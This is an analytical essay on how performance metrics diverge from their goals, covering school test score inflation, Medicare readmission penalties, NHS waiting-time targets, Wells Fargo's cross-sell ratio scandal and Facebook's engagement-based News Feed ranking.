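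Klein and colleagues had become suspicious of the state test because of an odd result in 20 Texas schools. About 2,000 fifth-graders there took the state test and, a few weeks later, three other tests. The table gives some of the correlations, where 1 means two tests rank pupils or schools almost identically and 0 means that scores on one don't help predict scores on the other.

| Pair of tests | Across pupils | Across schools |
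|---|---|---|
| Outside mathematics and outside multiple-choice science | 0.55 | 0.78 |
| State mathematics and outside mathematics | 0.46 | 0.02 |
| State mathematics and state reading | 0.81 | 0.85 |

Correlations between tests normally get stronger when scores are averaged by school, because averaging removes much of the luck in individual scores. This happened with the outside tests, but the correlation between state and outside mathematics scores disappeared, so a school's state mathematics score gave no indication of how its pupils did on the outside mathematics test. One would expect this if schools differed mainly in how hard they prepared for the state test. But the 20 schools came from one part of Texas and were not a representative sample, so Klein and colleagues are reluctant to draw conclusions from them.

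More recent data cover most of the country and show a smaller gap. *Two Watches* (reardon, Ho and Min, 2026) compares two-year changes between 2009 and 2024, leaving out the pandemic, and finds that state tests outpaced NAEP by about 0.05 standard deviations every two years. In the periods since 2015, the average state test rose by 0.04 while NAEP fell by 0.01. The paper doesn't claim that the whole gap is score inflation, because the tests may measure partly different skills. The typical error in NAEP's two-year change for a single state is also about as large as the average gap, so an official who looked at one state over two years could easily miss the gap or see one that wasn't there.

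In *Source of Lake Wobegon*, Richard Phelps argues that lax test security, not high stakes, is the main cause of score inflation. If high stakes caused it, he reasons, scores should be more inflated in grades close to a graduation exam than in grades further away. This is a reasonable test of the cause, which an audit alone can't identify. Score inflation doesn't seem to require formal rewards, though. The first study to identify it, which Koretz and others published in 1991, took place in a district where teachers felt strong pressure to raise scores but faced no tangible sanctions.

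### Did readmission penalties cost lives?

In October 2012 Medicare, the US federal health insurance programme mainly for people over 65, began cutting payments to hospitals whose patients returned within 30 days more often than expected. The penalties first covered heart attacks, heart failure and pneumonia. A readmission often means that a hospital sent someone home too early or without proper instructions, so hospitals could lower the rate by improving care. But they could also lower it by turning away someone who needed a bed, or by keeping a returning patient "under observation", which Medicare doesn't count as an admission.

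The recorded rate fell, partly because a change in billing standards let hospitals list more diagnoses. This made patients look sicker on paper, which lowered the rate because Medicare adjusts it for how sick patients are. In 2019 Christopher Ody and colleagues calculated that allowing for this change removed about half of the apparent improvement.

Ankur Gupta and colleagues followed about 115,000 Medicare patients with heart failure at hospitals in a clinical registry, and compared the years before the programme with the years of penalties. Readmissions within 30 days fell from 20.0% to 18.4%, while deaths within 30 days rose from 7.2% to 8.6%. However, if hospitals had started treating milder cases without admitting them, the patients they did admit would have been sicker and more likely to die. Researchers can adjust for this only as far as the registry records how sick patients are.

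In 2018 Rishi Wadhera and colleagues tried to allow for existing trends, using about eight million hospital stays. The share of heart-failure patients who died in the month after leaving hospital had already risen by 0.27 percentage points between two periods before the programme. It rose by another 0.49 points after Congress passed the programme in 2010, and by 0.52 points after the penalties began. Most of the increase was among patients who had not been readmitted, as one would expect if hospitals were keeping out people who needed care. But the team found no significant increase linked to the penalties when it counted deaths within 45 days of admission. Deaths after heart attacks, which the programme also covered, fell.

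Two other groups looked at similar Medicare records and found no sign of harm. Rohan Khera and colleagues checked whether the monthly trend in deaths changed when Congress announced the programme or when the penalties began. Deaths after discharge for heart failure were rising, but the trend didn't change at either point. Kumar Dharmarajan and colleagues compared hospitals and found that those that reduced readmissions most tended to do slightly better on deaths, although the correlation was very weak. If avoiding readmissions killed patients, deaths should have risen most at those hospitals.

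Both sides agree that more heart-failure patients were dying after they left hospital. They disagree about how many would have died without the penalties, which is hard to establish because the programme covered most of the country's general hospitals at once. Dharmarajan's comparison is good evidence against the simplest version of the concern that the penalties caused deaths, but it would miss any harm that affected all hospitals equally. The link to deaths is unproven, and there would probably be much less disagreement if Medicare had first introduced the penalties in randomly chosen regions.

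### Waiting times in England

In the early 2000s the British government set maximum waiting times for hospital treatment in England. It published each hospital's results, and managers who missed the targets could lose their jobs. Scotland had a very similar health service but did not adopt this regime, so Carol Propper and colleagues used it as a comparison. In 2008 they reported that the share of patients facing long waits for planned treatment had fallen in England relative to Scotland. In a 2010 paper they looked for the damage that theory predicts, but found no sign that hospitals had taken effort away from less closely monitored work or that patients left hospital in worse health.

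Steven Kelman and John Friedman (2009) studied a different target, which required emergency departments to admit, transfer or discharge patients within four hours. They found that waiting times improved dramatically, and they found no evidence of the side effects they tested for, which were gaming and effort taken away from other work.

Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood had given a much less favourable account in 2006. Ambulance services had to reach 75% of the most urgent calls within eight minutes, and inspectors found that about a third of services had "corrected" some of their response times. In surveys, patients reported more long waits in emergency departments than the hospitals did. At one eye hospital, managers met the target for new patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which didn't count towards it. Clinical incident reports showed that 25 patients lost their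 sight over two years as a result.

These accounts are compatible. Propper's team and Kelman and Friedman looked for damage in statistics on many hospitals, where harm to 25 people at one eye hospital would not show up. Bevan and Hood collected cases of gaming, which show that it happened and sometimes did terrible harm, but not how much of the national improvement was false. The comparison with Scotland is the best evidence that waits really got shorter, although the two countries differed in other ways too. The target probably helped most patients and badly hurt some whose care it didn't measure.

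### Why some targets worked better than others

The English target rewarded shorter waits, which are valuable in themselves. A patient who has her hip replaced four months sooner spends four months less in pain, even if nothing else about her care improves. Most patients in the arrhythmia trial could not feel their extra heartbeats, so suppressing them was worthwhile only if it helped people live longer. Avoiding a readmission falls between these two cases, because staying at home is good for a patient who is well but dangerous for one who isn't.

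Whether people game a target also depends on whether they have an honest way to meet it that is easier than the alternatives. A hospital with a badly organized waiting list can shorten it by scheduling operations better. A teacher who has to produce a large gain every year will run out of honest ways to raise scores, but she can use last year's questions to predict roughly what the next test will ask. Texas published its questions after each test, and the next year's looked much the same. Koretz thinks systems that demand large gains year after year are especially likely to inflate scores.

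The eye hospital fits the multitask model. New and returning patients needed the same appointments, but only new patients counted toward the target. If the target had covered both groups, managers could not have met it by making one wait for the other. A broader target of this kind would not have helped with encainide or torcetrapib, because the harm came from the drugs themselves rather than from neglect, and only counting deaths could have revealed it.

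## The record of Wells Fargo's cross-sell ratio

From at least 2000 until 2016, the American bank Wells Fargo published the average number of its products that each customer household had. It called this the *cross-sell ratio*, after the practice of selling further products to existing customers. A household with a checking account, a savings account, a debit card and a credit card had four products. The ratio covered the Community Bank, the division that ran the branches and brought in more than half of the company's revenue. The ratio kept rising until 2014 and was 6.16 at the end of 2013.

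Wells Fargo's stated aim was to sell customers products they wanted, needed and would use. It told investors that it did so, and it cited the rising cross-sell ratio as proof that the strategy was working. Nobody ran a trial to test that claim, so the evidence consists of emails, account records and interviews that investigators collected afterwards. The most important document is the Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts*, in which the bank admitted in 2020 that the ratio had included many products that customers never used or never agreed to. The executives it describes were not party to those admissions. The *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017), by the Independent Directors of the Board of Wells Fargo, has more detail about the branches, although critics have questioned how independent it was.

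### How the ratio reached the branches

Wells Fargo began measuring cross-selling systematically after its 1998 merger with Norwest, a bank that already did so. Each year the Community Bank's leaders set a plan for how many products the branches should sell, nearly always more than the year before. They called these "50/50 plans" because they expected only half the regions to meet them. They divided each plan among regions, districts and branches, and frequent reports ranked managers against each other.

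Sales also affected pay. In early 2012, a banker who made about nine qualifying sales a day could earn a $250 bonus for the quarter, and one who made 13 could earn $800. Sales accounted for a third of the requirements for district managers' bonuses. Tayan writes in *The Wells Fargo Cross-Selling Scandal* that the bonus calculation for senior executives did not include the cross-sell ratio. But the bank admitted that growth in the ratio affected the pay of some executives, including Carrie Tolstedt, who ran the Community Bank from 2007 to 2016. Both could be true if the ratio influenced how her superiors judged her without appearing in a formula.

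Employees who broke the rules mostly blamed pressure from managers rather than the bonuses. Many believed they would lose their jobs if they missed their goals. This explanation may have been partly self-serving, but it fits the other evidence the directors' investigators found.

By about 2010, many people in the Community Bank thought branches could not meet their sales plans by selling products customers would use. Existing customers already had many products, and new regulations had made some of them less profitable. In October 2012 the division's risk officer asked a colleague why Tolstedt was preparing a plan they knew was unattainable. The colleague replied that she was "backed up against the wall due to the cross-sell metric". The division was now setting sales targets partly to keep the ratio rising, although the ratio was supposed to reflect what customers needed.

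### How unused products raised it

Between 2002 and 2016, Wells Fargo opened millions of unauthorized or fraudulent accounts and products. Employees forged signatures, opened accounts in existing customers' names and invented PINs to activate debit cards that nobody had ordered.

In other cases the customer agreed but had no use for the product. Bankers talked people into a second checking account, and some sold accounts to their own families. One branch manager had a teenage daughter with 24 accounts and a husband with 21. In Arizona, district managers taught branches to sell a customer several accounts on the same day by inventing reasons the customer needed them.

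The bank usually closed a checking or savings account within 90 days if it never received any money, but an unused debit card or bill-payment service could stay in the ratio for up to four years. Debit cards were the largest category in the ratio.

Even so, issuing the same number of unused cards each year can't keep the ratio rising forever. Suppose a branch issues 100 a year and each counts for four years. The total reaches 400 in the fourth year and then stops rising, because each year's new cards replace the ones that no longer count. To keep the total rising, the branch has to issue more unused cards each year than the year before.

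The sales plans made this worse because leaders rarely allowed for the fake and unwanted products in the previous year's sales when they set goals. Suppose a branch sells 1,000 products, of which customers want 800, and the next plan requires 5% more. If demand stays the same, the branch must now sell 250 unwanted products instead of 200, a 25% increase. Regional leaders complained to their superiors about this effect, and some called the unwanted accounts "junk".

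### The record year

Wells Fargo announced that the Community Bank had achieved a record cross-sell ratio in 2013. The ratio had risen by 0.11 in a year, or 11 more products for every hundred households.

During that year the bank started counting global remittance accounts, which customers use to send money abroad, without ever telling investors. These accounts contributed 0.04 of the growth of 0.11 products per household. The other 0.07 came from an increase in products that had been inactive for at least a year. Apart from the new category, the average household was using no more of the bank's products than a year earlier.

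The bank counted only active remittance accounts, so it could evidently tell active products from inactive ones. Yet it had always included inactive products of other kinds.

These figures are the clearest evidence that Wells Fargo's cross-sell ratio diverged from its intended goal, because they break one rise in the ratio into its parts. But they cover only one year, and a larger share of the earlier growth may have been real.

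Fraud explains little of the ratio's level. FTI Consulting, which the directors' lawyers hired, recalculated it without the accounts opened between May 2011 and July 2015 that had never received money or might have been unauthorized. Removing them lowered the ratio by at most 0.04 and changed the direction of the trend in only two quarters. This is good evidence that fake accounts did not produce most of the reported growth.

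But FTI did not remove unused debit cards or bill-payment services. Executives later recognized that up to 10% of the accounts in the ratio had gone unused for a year. Ten percent of 6.16 is about 0.6, or roughly 15 times FTI's largest figure. Some of those products may have been useful once, and the two estimates don't cover the same period. Still, the ratio probably misled investors mainly because it included idle products, and only slightly because employees had invented some of them.

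### How employees got around the checks

The Community Bank also tracked the quality of its sales with a *rolling funding rate*, the share of new checking and savings accounts into which customers put more than a token amount. Customers can have good reasons for leaving an account empty, but a low rate suggests that bankers are selling accounts people don't want. The rate fell from about 90% in 2005 to below 80% in 2012, while the cross-sell ratio was rising. From 2008 on, it was below the monthly average every January, when a campaign called Jump into January gave bankers higher daily targets.

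The bank then tied rewards to this check. Bankers received credit for a new account only if it contained a minimum deposit, at one time $100. From 2010, district managers risked a smaller bonus if their funding rate fell below 85%. Some employees responded with *simulated funding*, in which they opened an account without the customer's permission and moved the minimum deposit into it from one of the customer's other accounts or used their own money. The accounting firm PwC identified about 1.5 million deposit accounts that employees might have opened and funded in this way between 2011 and 2015, though it did not establish this in every case.

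Other managers treated the minimum funding rate as an allowance for unfunded accounts. Pam Conboy, who led the Arizona region, told a district manager to keep branches above a funding rate of 87.5%, but with a reminder of the "opportunity costs" of having every account funded. She thought a branch with no unfunded accounts was probably missing sales.

The reported funding rate fell for years despite simulated funding, so anyone who looked at it could see that something was wrong. The real decline was probably steeper.

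The bank also surveyed customers about its service, and the results counted toward bonuses. To keep dissatisfied customers out of the surveys, some employees entered false phone numbers or replaced a customer's email address with their own. The bank lost at least 192 customers' phone numbers because one branch manager and her staff falsified them. Altered contact details could also keep customers from learning about accounts opened in their names. Millions of accounts had a Wells Fargo email address, a generic phone number, or the address of a branch or an employee's home.

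John Stumpf, the chief executive from 2007 to 2016, took the favourable survey results as a sign that Tolstedt was running the Community Bank well. In a 2015 email, he wrote that about two thirds of the employees who lost their jobs for gaming had been "gaming the monitoring of the system", for example by changing phone numbers. He offered this as evidence that the bank wasn't forcing products on customers. But changing phone numbers was one way employees kept customers from reporting that products had been forced on them.

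### Why the ratio stalled as conduct improved

The bank lowered its sales goals modestly in 2013 and started to tighten its controls. It took further steps after the Los Angeles Times published articles about fraud and sales pressure in October and December of that year. The cross-sell ratio then stopped rising, while other measures began to improve.

| Measure | Up to 2013 | After 2013 |
|---|---|---|
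| Cross-sell ratio | Rising, to 6.16 | Flat in the second quarter of 2014, then falling |
| Rolling funding rate | About 90% in 2005, below 80% in 2012 | Above 95% by 2016 |
| Allegations of sales misconduct per quarter | 288 in mid-2007, 1,469 in late 2013 | 958 in early 2016 |
| Accounts with possible simulated funding | Peaks in early 2012 and the third quarter of 2013 | Steady fall until July 2015 |

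An investor who saw only the ratio would have thought the bank was improving until 2013 and then started to slip. Allegations are an imperfect measure of misconduct, because publicity and closer monitoring can increase their number. But the number of allegations fell after 2013, even though the bank received more publicity and monitored its staff more closely.

The bank admitted to the Department of Justice that the ratio flattened largely because sales growth had slowed, partly as a result of tighter controls. Products from earlier years were also dropping out of the count. If the example branch with 400 unused cards stopped issuing them, its total would fall by 100 a year until none were left.

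At a conference in May 2014, someone asked Tolstedt why growth in the ratio was slowing. She replied that the trend was not bad news and gave three harmless explanations, though she had no evidence that two of them were having much effect that year. She was right in the sense that a slowdown due to fewer improper sales was good news, but she couldn't give that reason without revealing the misconduct. When an analyst asked about the decline two years later, she mentioned low interest rates and an influx of new customers, who start with fewer products, but again left out the disappearance of low-quality accounts.

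### The measure that investors never saw

The US Securities and Exchange Commission asked Wells Fargo how it calculated the ratio. In January 2015 the bank described it as a ratio of products "used by customers". Earlier descriptions had mostly referred to products per household. The bank also used the new wording in its annual reports for 2014 and 2015, even though Tolstedt and other executives knew that the ratio included many products customers didn't use.

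Several months later, the Community Bank's leaders began to develop a measure, *active cross-sell*, that would have matched the new wording by counting only products that customers had used. While developing it, they recognized that up to 10% of the accounts in the published ratio had been idle for a year. They considered releasing the new measure but never did, partly because Tolstedt and others worried that investors would ask about past sales practices.

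Employees could have gamed active cross-sell too. The bank gave credit for a bill-payment account only after the customer had made a payment, so bankers encouraged customers to make token payments. But if the bank had published both ratios, investors could have compared them and seen how many products were idle.

### Who knew and who was misled

Branch employees commonly called manipulating their sales figures "gaming". Senior managers in the Community Bank had warnings about it from 2002, when the bank dismissed a group of employees at a branch in Fort Collins, Colorado. In 2004, an internal investigator reported that gaming cases had increased from 63 in 2000 to a projected 680 that year, and recommended that the bank consider reducing or abolishing sales goals. The report reached the chief auditor and others, but the directors' investigators found no evidence that it went further up. In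 2005, another investigator described the problem as "spiraling out of control".

In a 2004 email to Stumpf, Tolstedt warned that a bank that paid its staff for daily sales alone was "asking for trouble" and would end up with low-value, unfunded accounts. According to the Independent Directors of the Board of Wells Fargo, she did not follow her own advice.

Warnings also came from outside the bank. The House Financial Services Committee Republicans' *Uniquely Flawed* (2020) cites 2009 surveys in which customers resented the bank's constant attempts to sell them more products. It also criticizes regulators under President Obama for acting too slowly. The criticism is partisan, but the Los Angeles Times exposed the problem nearly three years before regulators announced penalties.

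In 2013, internal auditors reviewed the bank's systems for detecting misconduct and rated them "Effective" because the bank was catching and dismissing offenders. They did not interview bankers to find out why there were so many offenders. They also rated the Community Bank's culture "Strong" that year.

From at least 2002, a committee of the board of directors received papers that mentioned sales gaming, usually among many other matters. But management did not list sales practices as a noteworthy risk until February 2014, and a year later it lowered its rating of the risk from high to medium.

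In May 2015 the board's risk committee asked how many employees had lost their jobs over sales practices. A draft presentation included the answer, about 1% of regional bank staff in each of the two previous years, but someone removed it during a conference call. Every participant the investigators interviewed claimed not to remember why. The committee learned only of 230 dismissals from one investigation, while the totals, including resignations, were 1,229 for 2013 and 1,293 for 2014. The directors did not learn of the approximately 5,300 dismissals since 2011 until the bank settled with regulators in September 2016.

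Investors had less information than the board and had relied on the ratio for years. After the settlements, three sharp falls in the share price reduced the company's market value by about $7.8 billion. Some of that loss presumably reflected expected fines and political criticism rather than a change in how investors viewed the ratio.

### The executives' defence

Wells Fargo's leaders argued that a small minority was to blame and that "99 percent of the people were getting it right". Stumpf had reached this view by late 2013, when he heard that the Community Bank was dismissing about 1% of its staff each year for sales violations. Matthew Raphaelson, who oversaw the sales goals, thought a similar figure was low enough to show that the bank's employees were more ethical than the general population, though he admitted that he had no data to support this.

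The 1% included only the people the bank caught. It was also an annual figure, so over several years the bank dismissed a larger share of everyone who worked there. It didn't include people who had sold unwanted products without breaking any rule.

The leaders also pointed out that the direct financial harm was small. According to Tayan, about 115,000 of the two million suspect accounts had incurred fees, totaling $2.6 million, which the bank refunded. But the misconduct also damaged some customers' credit ratings and involved the misuse of their personal information.

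A more serious defence was that stricter rules would also discourage good sales. Managers called unused and unwanted products "slippage" and thought every retailer had some. One compared an unused account to a bread maker, which people buy with good intentions and never use. He feared that if the bank punished every bad sale, bankers would become too cautious to offer products that customers would like. Many witnesses recalled Raphaelson arguing that ten low-quality accounts were acceptable if they produced one good one.

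Some unused accounts are unavoidable, and a bank that tolerated none would probably lose useful sales. That justifies a stable level of unused accounts, but the funding rate fell for years. Low-quality accounts also cost the bank money. Tolstedt declined, on her lawyers' advice, to be interviewed by the directors' lawyers, so their description of her motives relies on her emails and other people's recollections.

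### Doubts about the directors' report

In their report, the directors blamed Tolstedt, Stumpf and other executives for most of what went wrong, and criticized themselves much less. *American Banker*'s "Report that cleared Wells Fargo board of misconduct gets a second look" (2021) describes a conflict of interest that the report did not disclose. Shearman & Sterling, the law firm that conducted the investigation, was also defending the directors against a shareholder lawsuit over the same scandal. A person familiar with the firm's work denied that there was a conflict and noted that regulators and Congress were watching closely.

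Six months after the report, a federal judge allowed the shareholders' case to proceed. He ruled that they had plausibly argued that several warning signs should have alerted the board to the fraud. The parties later settled, so no court decided whether the board had known. In 2018 the Federal Reserve criticized the board for failing to demand detailed plans from management.

These objections mainly affect the report's conclusions about who was responsible. A law firm defending the directors had reason to emphasize that executives had misled them. The ratio's 2013 breakdown and the story of active cross-sell don't depend on the firm's account, because the bank admitted both to the Department of Justice.

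### Penalties and restrictions

In September 2016 Wells Fargo agreed to pay $185 million to regulators and the city of Los Angeles. It ended product sales goals in its branches that October and introduced bonuses based on customer service. Between the start of the Trump administration and March 2020, it paid more than $4 billion to federal regulators and the Department of Justice, partly for unrelated misconduct involving car insurance, mortgages and other products.

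The directors withdrew more than $180 million in pay from senior leaders, including about $69 million from Stumpf and $66 million from Tolstedt. American Banker reported that by 2021, Stumpf and three other former executives had also agreed to pay a total of $24.5 million to settle charges by the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, the bank's main regulator. The regulator was still pursuing others, including Claudia Russ Anderson, the Community Bank's former risk officer, who denied the charges. After 35 days of testimony, administrative judge McNeil (2022) proposed in *Recommended Decision* that she pay $10 million and the regulator ban her from banking.

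The most unusual penalty was a limit on the bank's size. In 2018 the Federal Reserve barred Wells Fargo from growing beyond $1.95 trillion in assets until it improved its governance and risk management. The cap lasted until 2025. In March 2026 the Federal Reserve Board (2026) ended the rest of its 2018 enforcement action after deciding that the bank had met every condition. According to Schroeder (2026), this removed the last of the extra supervision that regulators had imposed because of the scandal.

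## Facebook's internal evidence on ranking by engagement

Facebook, the social network owned by Meta, had much better ways to check its metrics than Wells Fargo, which never ran a trial to find out whether its cross-sell ratio reflected what customers wanted. Facebook's staff try out changes with *A/B tests*, which give two versions of a product to randomly chosen users and compare the metrics. They also survey users about what they see. In January 2018 Facebook reorganized its News Feed around a score for "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. Over the next two years its own researchers collected evidence that the score was rewarding quarrels and false stories.

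Much of this became public because Frances Haugen, a former product manager, gave a large collection of internal documents to the US Securities and Exchange Commission and to Congress in 2021. The Wall Street Journal published the first articles about them, and a group of 17 news organizations later obtained redacted copies.

### How the feed ranks posts

Friends, groups and pages produce more posts than most users will ever read, so Facebook's software ranks them. Merrill and Oremus (2021) explain in *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’* that each time a user refreshes the feed, the software gives every post a single score and sorts the posts by it. The software uses more than 10,000 signals to predict how likely the user is to like, comment on or share a post, and each of these actions has a weight.

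Suppose a like has a weight of 1 and a long comment has a weight of 30. A predicted 40% chance that a user will like a post adds 0.4 to its score. A predicted 2% chance that she will write a long comment on another post adds 0.6 to that post's score. A post that provokes one reader in 50 to write a long comment can therefore rank above one that 20 readers in 50 would like.

Facebook can also demote a post that its software classifies as harmful, for example by cutting its score in half. In 2019 a Facebook data scientist found that scores had no upper limit. The average post scored a few hundred, but some scored as much as a billion and could still reach the top of the feed after their scores were halved.

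### What counted as a meaningful interaction

Facebook used MSI both to rank posts and to judge how well the News Feed was doing. Metz's *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* gives the point values from an internal note of December 2017.

| Action | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction such as "love" or "angry", or a reshare with no added text | 5 |
| Reply to an event invitation | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

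A comment was significant if it contained at least five different "tokens" (roughly words). A message or reshare could also qualify by including a photo or video. Facebook then multiplied the points by a number that depended on the relationship between the two people, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* reports the same points for likes, reactions and comments, but up to 30 for replies to event invitations.

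Two hypothetical posts can each attract 100 actions and score very differently. In the first, a woman writes that her mother is home from hospital. She gets 80 likes, 15 "love" reactions and five significant comments, all from friends. If friends' actions count in full, she scores 80 + 75 + 150 = 305. In the second, a man spreads a false rumour that the council is closing the local park. He gets 20 likes, 30 "angry" reactions, ten plain reshares and 40 significant comments, most of them insults, for a score of 20 + 150 + 50 + 1,200 = 1,420. Even if everyone involved is a stranger, he scores 426. The formula gives longer comments more points regardless of what they say.

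Facebook set these weights in just over a month. It surveyed over 69,000 people in five countries about which kinds of feedback they found meaningful, and they cared more about who interacted with them than about how. Many also put little value on reshares of their posts, because they saw a reshare as an exchange between the person resharing and that person's friends.

But the surveys were only one source for the weights. Staff also used experiments, in which some posts received extra likes or comments, to predict how many more posts people would then write. An action could therefore get a high weight because it kept people posting, whether or not they found it meaningful. Jenna Burrell of the research group Data & Society told Metz that the survey work looked quite limited, since the note doesn't mention asking people about the content of posts or comments. A Facebook spokeswoman replied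 that a lot of internal and external research had gone into MSI, and that the company had tested three versions of the scale on some users before the launch.

### What improved in 2018

Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, presented the change as a way to strengthen relationships and improve users' well-being. He cited research suggesting that passively watching videos was worse for people than interacting with other people. He also predicted that people would spend less time on Facebook but find that time more valuable.

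The company had another, less publicized reason for introducing MSI. Comments, likes and reshares had declined throughout 2017, and staff feared that people might eventually stop using Facebook. Data scientists studied the decline but, as one of them wrote in 2020, "never really figured out why metrics declined". Reversing the decline was a second aim of MSI from the start, and success at either aim could be mistaken for success at both.

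In tests run in August 2018, comments fell more slowly with the emphasis on MSI than without it. The emphasis also mostly increased the number of people using Facebook each day. Time spent on the platform fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted.

In a November 2019 note reviewing the year, Facebook researchers called MSI "beneficial for most metrics". According to Metz, the increases they listed included likes and comments between users, revenue, and the time users spent looking at their feeds. The increase in feed time seems to contradict the August tests. Both findings could be right if people spent less time on Facebook overall but more of it reading their feeds, or if the effect changed during the year.

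The gains were also uneven. In April 2018, Facebook found that MSI was reducing the number of daily users on Android phones in India, and by the end of September it was showing more recommended video in 11 countries. In early 2019, the ranking team concluded that optimizing for MSI no longer increased sessions, the number of times people opened Facebook, by much.

### Signs that the feed was getting worse

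In the summer of 2018, Facebook's data scientists repeatedly surveyed users and found that many thought their feeds had gotten worse. The surveys were an independent check, since the ranking software was optimizing for reactions and comments, not for survey answers. But Hagey and Horwitz give no percentages and don't mention whether people who still had the old ranking answered differently. Some users may also have been annoyed with Facebook for other reasons, such as the news in March that the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on millions of them.

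One memo reported that posts from close connections were more trustworthy than posts from distant acquaintances, and that users found them more meaningful. But according to Hagey and Horwitz, the extra weight on comments and reshares outweighed this benefit. Company researchers wrote that "misinformation, toxicity, and violent content are inordinately prevalent among reshares".

In the autumn of 2018 Jonah Peretti, the head of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that his most divisive material was doing best under the new formula. A post called "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying" had received 16,000 comments, many from people arguing about race, while articles about animals and self-care did poorly. Peretti had an interest in the matter, because BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen by 13% in the first half of the year. But a Facebook researcher then found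 that links to BuzzFeed got more clicks when the comments under them were more negative, and saw the same pattern at 13 other popular publishers and websites. This correlation doesn't show that negative comments led to more clicks, since an upsetting story might attract both, but it still gave publishers a reason to upset people.

In April 2019 two Facebook researchers reported that political parties in several countries had described a similar incentive to the company. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the negative share of its posts had risen from half to 80%, and attributed the shift to the new ranking. Spanish parties had learned that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. Parties in Taiwan and India had similar complaints.

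Parties have an incentive to blame Facebook for their own behaviour, and nobody seems to have counted the Polish party's posts independently. But the admission was embarrassing and the parties made it to Facebook itself, which makes their account more credible. The risk-protection firm Constella Intelligence measured a 43% increase in insults and threats on Spanish political pages over 15 months. This is weaker evidence because the period began with clashes over Catalan independence in the autumn of 2017, before MSI existed.

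An ordinary A/B test could not have predicted how the parties would respond. If Facebook tries a new ranking on 1% of its users, a party still writes its posts for the other 99% and has no reason to change them. Parties adapt only after the launch. Users kept on the old ranking then see the angrier posts too, so a later test comparing the two groups will miss part of the harm.

### The dispute over downstream MSI

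In April 2019 a data scientist at Facebook proposed showing people fewer "deep reshares", posts that reach someone who is neither a friend nor a follower of the original author. His colleagues later focused on a part of the algorithm called *downstream MSI*, which raised a post in a user's feed if the software predicted that people further down the chain of reshares would comment on it or share it. A rumour could therefore appear near the top of a user's feed partly because her friends' friends were likely to argue about it.

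Early tests showed that reducing downstream MSI for posts about politics and health limited the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in spring 2020. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, then asked Zuckerberg about extending it to other kinds of posts. She wrote to colleagues afterwards that he was open to testing the idea, but "we wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact".

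This condition meant that fixes for the metric's problems were judged by their effect on the metric itself. Suppose 5% of all MSI points came from people insulting each other under false stories. A fix that removed only those exchanges would lower MSI by 5%, and that drop would count against the fix. The more of the score that came from harmful interactions, the harder it would be to approve a change that reduced them.

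The concern behind the condition was reasonable, because comments also include real conversations between friends, and a clumsy repair could have suppressed those too. But a fall in MSI doesn't show whether the lost comments were those conversations or the ones the repair was meant to reduce. To find out, someone would have had to ask users about the comments that disappeared, or read a sample of them.

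Facebook kept testing the idea in places where it feared violence. In an undated plan, *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, staff proposed removing the downstream prediction for all posts in most of the countries they considered most at risk, excluding the United States. They would compare this with two other ways of slowing reshares for a month, using 3% of users for the three changes and another 1% as a control group. They proposed covering all posts partly because the software for recognizing political posts missed many of them in those countries, so a change limited to political posts would miss them too. The staff planned to measure misinformation, inflammatory content, and the effects on MSI and sessions.

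In August 2021 Facebook announced that it was gradually expanding tests that gave less weight to how likely people were to comment on or share political posts. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, told Hagey and Horwitz that, for sensitive subjects such as politics, the company now thought the downsides of relying on engagement outweighed the benefits.

### Demoting posts that users called bad for the world

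In November 2020, Facebook's engineers and data scientists described to colleagues a series of experiments that most clearly showed the conflict between a better feed and the company's metrics. Roose, Isaac and Frenkel (2020) reviewed an internal summary of the results and first reported the experiments in the New York Times, in *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth*.

The team first asked users whether posts they had seen were good or bad for the world. Posts that reached many people were more likely to be rated bad. The team then trained a model to predict which posts users would rate as bad for the world, and demoted those posts.

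In early tests, users saw fewer objectionable posts, as intended, but they also opened Facebook less often. "The results were good except that it led to a decrease in sessions," the team wrote. In a second experiment, the model demoted a larger set of posts less strongly. Users saw a greater number of objectionable posts than in the early tests, but they opened Facebook as often as before and spent as much time there. Facebook approved the second version.

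The fall in sessions is hard to interpret. People may have opened Facebook less because the feed had become dull, which would be a loss to them, or because they had stopped returning to check on arguments and were glad of it. A survey asking whether people were happier with the stronger version would have helped to tell these apart, but Roose and colleagues mention none. They also don't give the size of the fall, so readers can't judge how much Facebook would have had to give up.

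Joe Osborne, a Facebook spokesman, told the reporters that no change to the News Feed "is ever solely made because of its impact on time spent". That may be true, but the team had written about sessions rather than time spent, and a metric can decide the outcome without being the only consideration. The weaker version was still better than doing nothing, and it kept as much of the benefit as Facebook could find without losing visits.

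### What happened when anger counted for nothing

In 2017, when Facebook started giving reactions five times the weight of a like, a staff member warned that favouring controversial posts could let in more spam and abuse. Users had no way of knowing how their clicks affected the ranking of posts. Zuckerberg once publicly suggested using the angry reaction to show dislike of a post, although doing so made the software show similar posts more often.

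By 2019 data scientists had found that angry reactions were much more common on false or low-quality posts about politics and health. That year staff proposed lowering the weights of several reactions, but the company rejected a worldwide change at the last minute. Some employees had argued that anger was a normal emotion and could be essential to protests against corrupt governments.

Further research found that users consistently disliked getting angry reactions on their own posts, which was direct evidence against counting those reactions as meaningful. Facebook had already lowered the weight of all reactions from five to four in 2018. It lowered the weight again to 1.5 in 2020, and that autumn it cut the weight of angry reactions to zero. Metz reports that staff asked the communications department whether zero or 0.5 would be easier to defend in public.

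Merrill and Oremus report that after the change to zero, users saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence, and were as active on Facebook as before. The company had put off this repair for more than a year.

In 2020 users clicked "angry" 429 million times a week, "love" 11 billion times and "like" 63 billion times. By a rough calculation, even at five points each, the angry clicks would have produced less than 2% of the points from these three buttons. Removing those points could therefore have little effect on overall engagement but a large effect on the posts where angry clicks were concentrated.

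The result is less useful as a guide to other repairs. Facebook made further changes at about the same time, such as raising "love" and "sad" to two points and no longer counting single-character comments, which may explain some of the improvement. Comments also affected the score far more than reactions did. With the new weights for reactions and the old ones for everything else, the rumour about the park would still outscore the mother's return from hospital, by 1,270 to 260, or by 381 to 260 if the rumour's interactions were between strangers.

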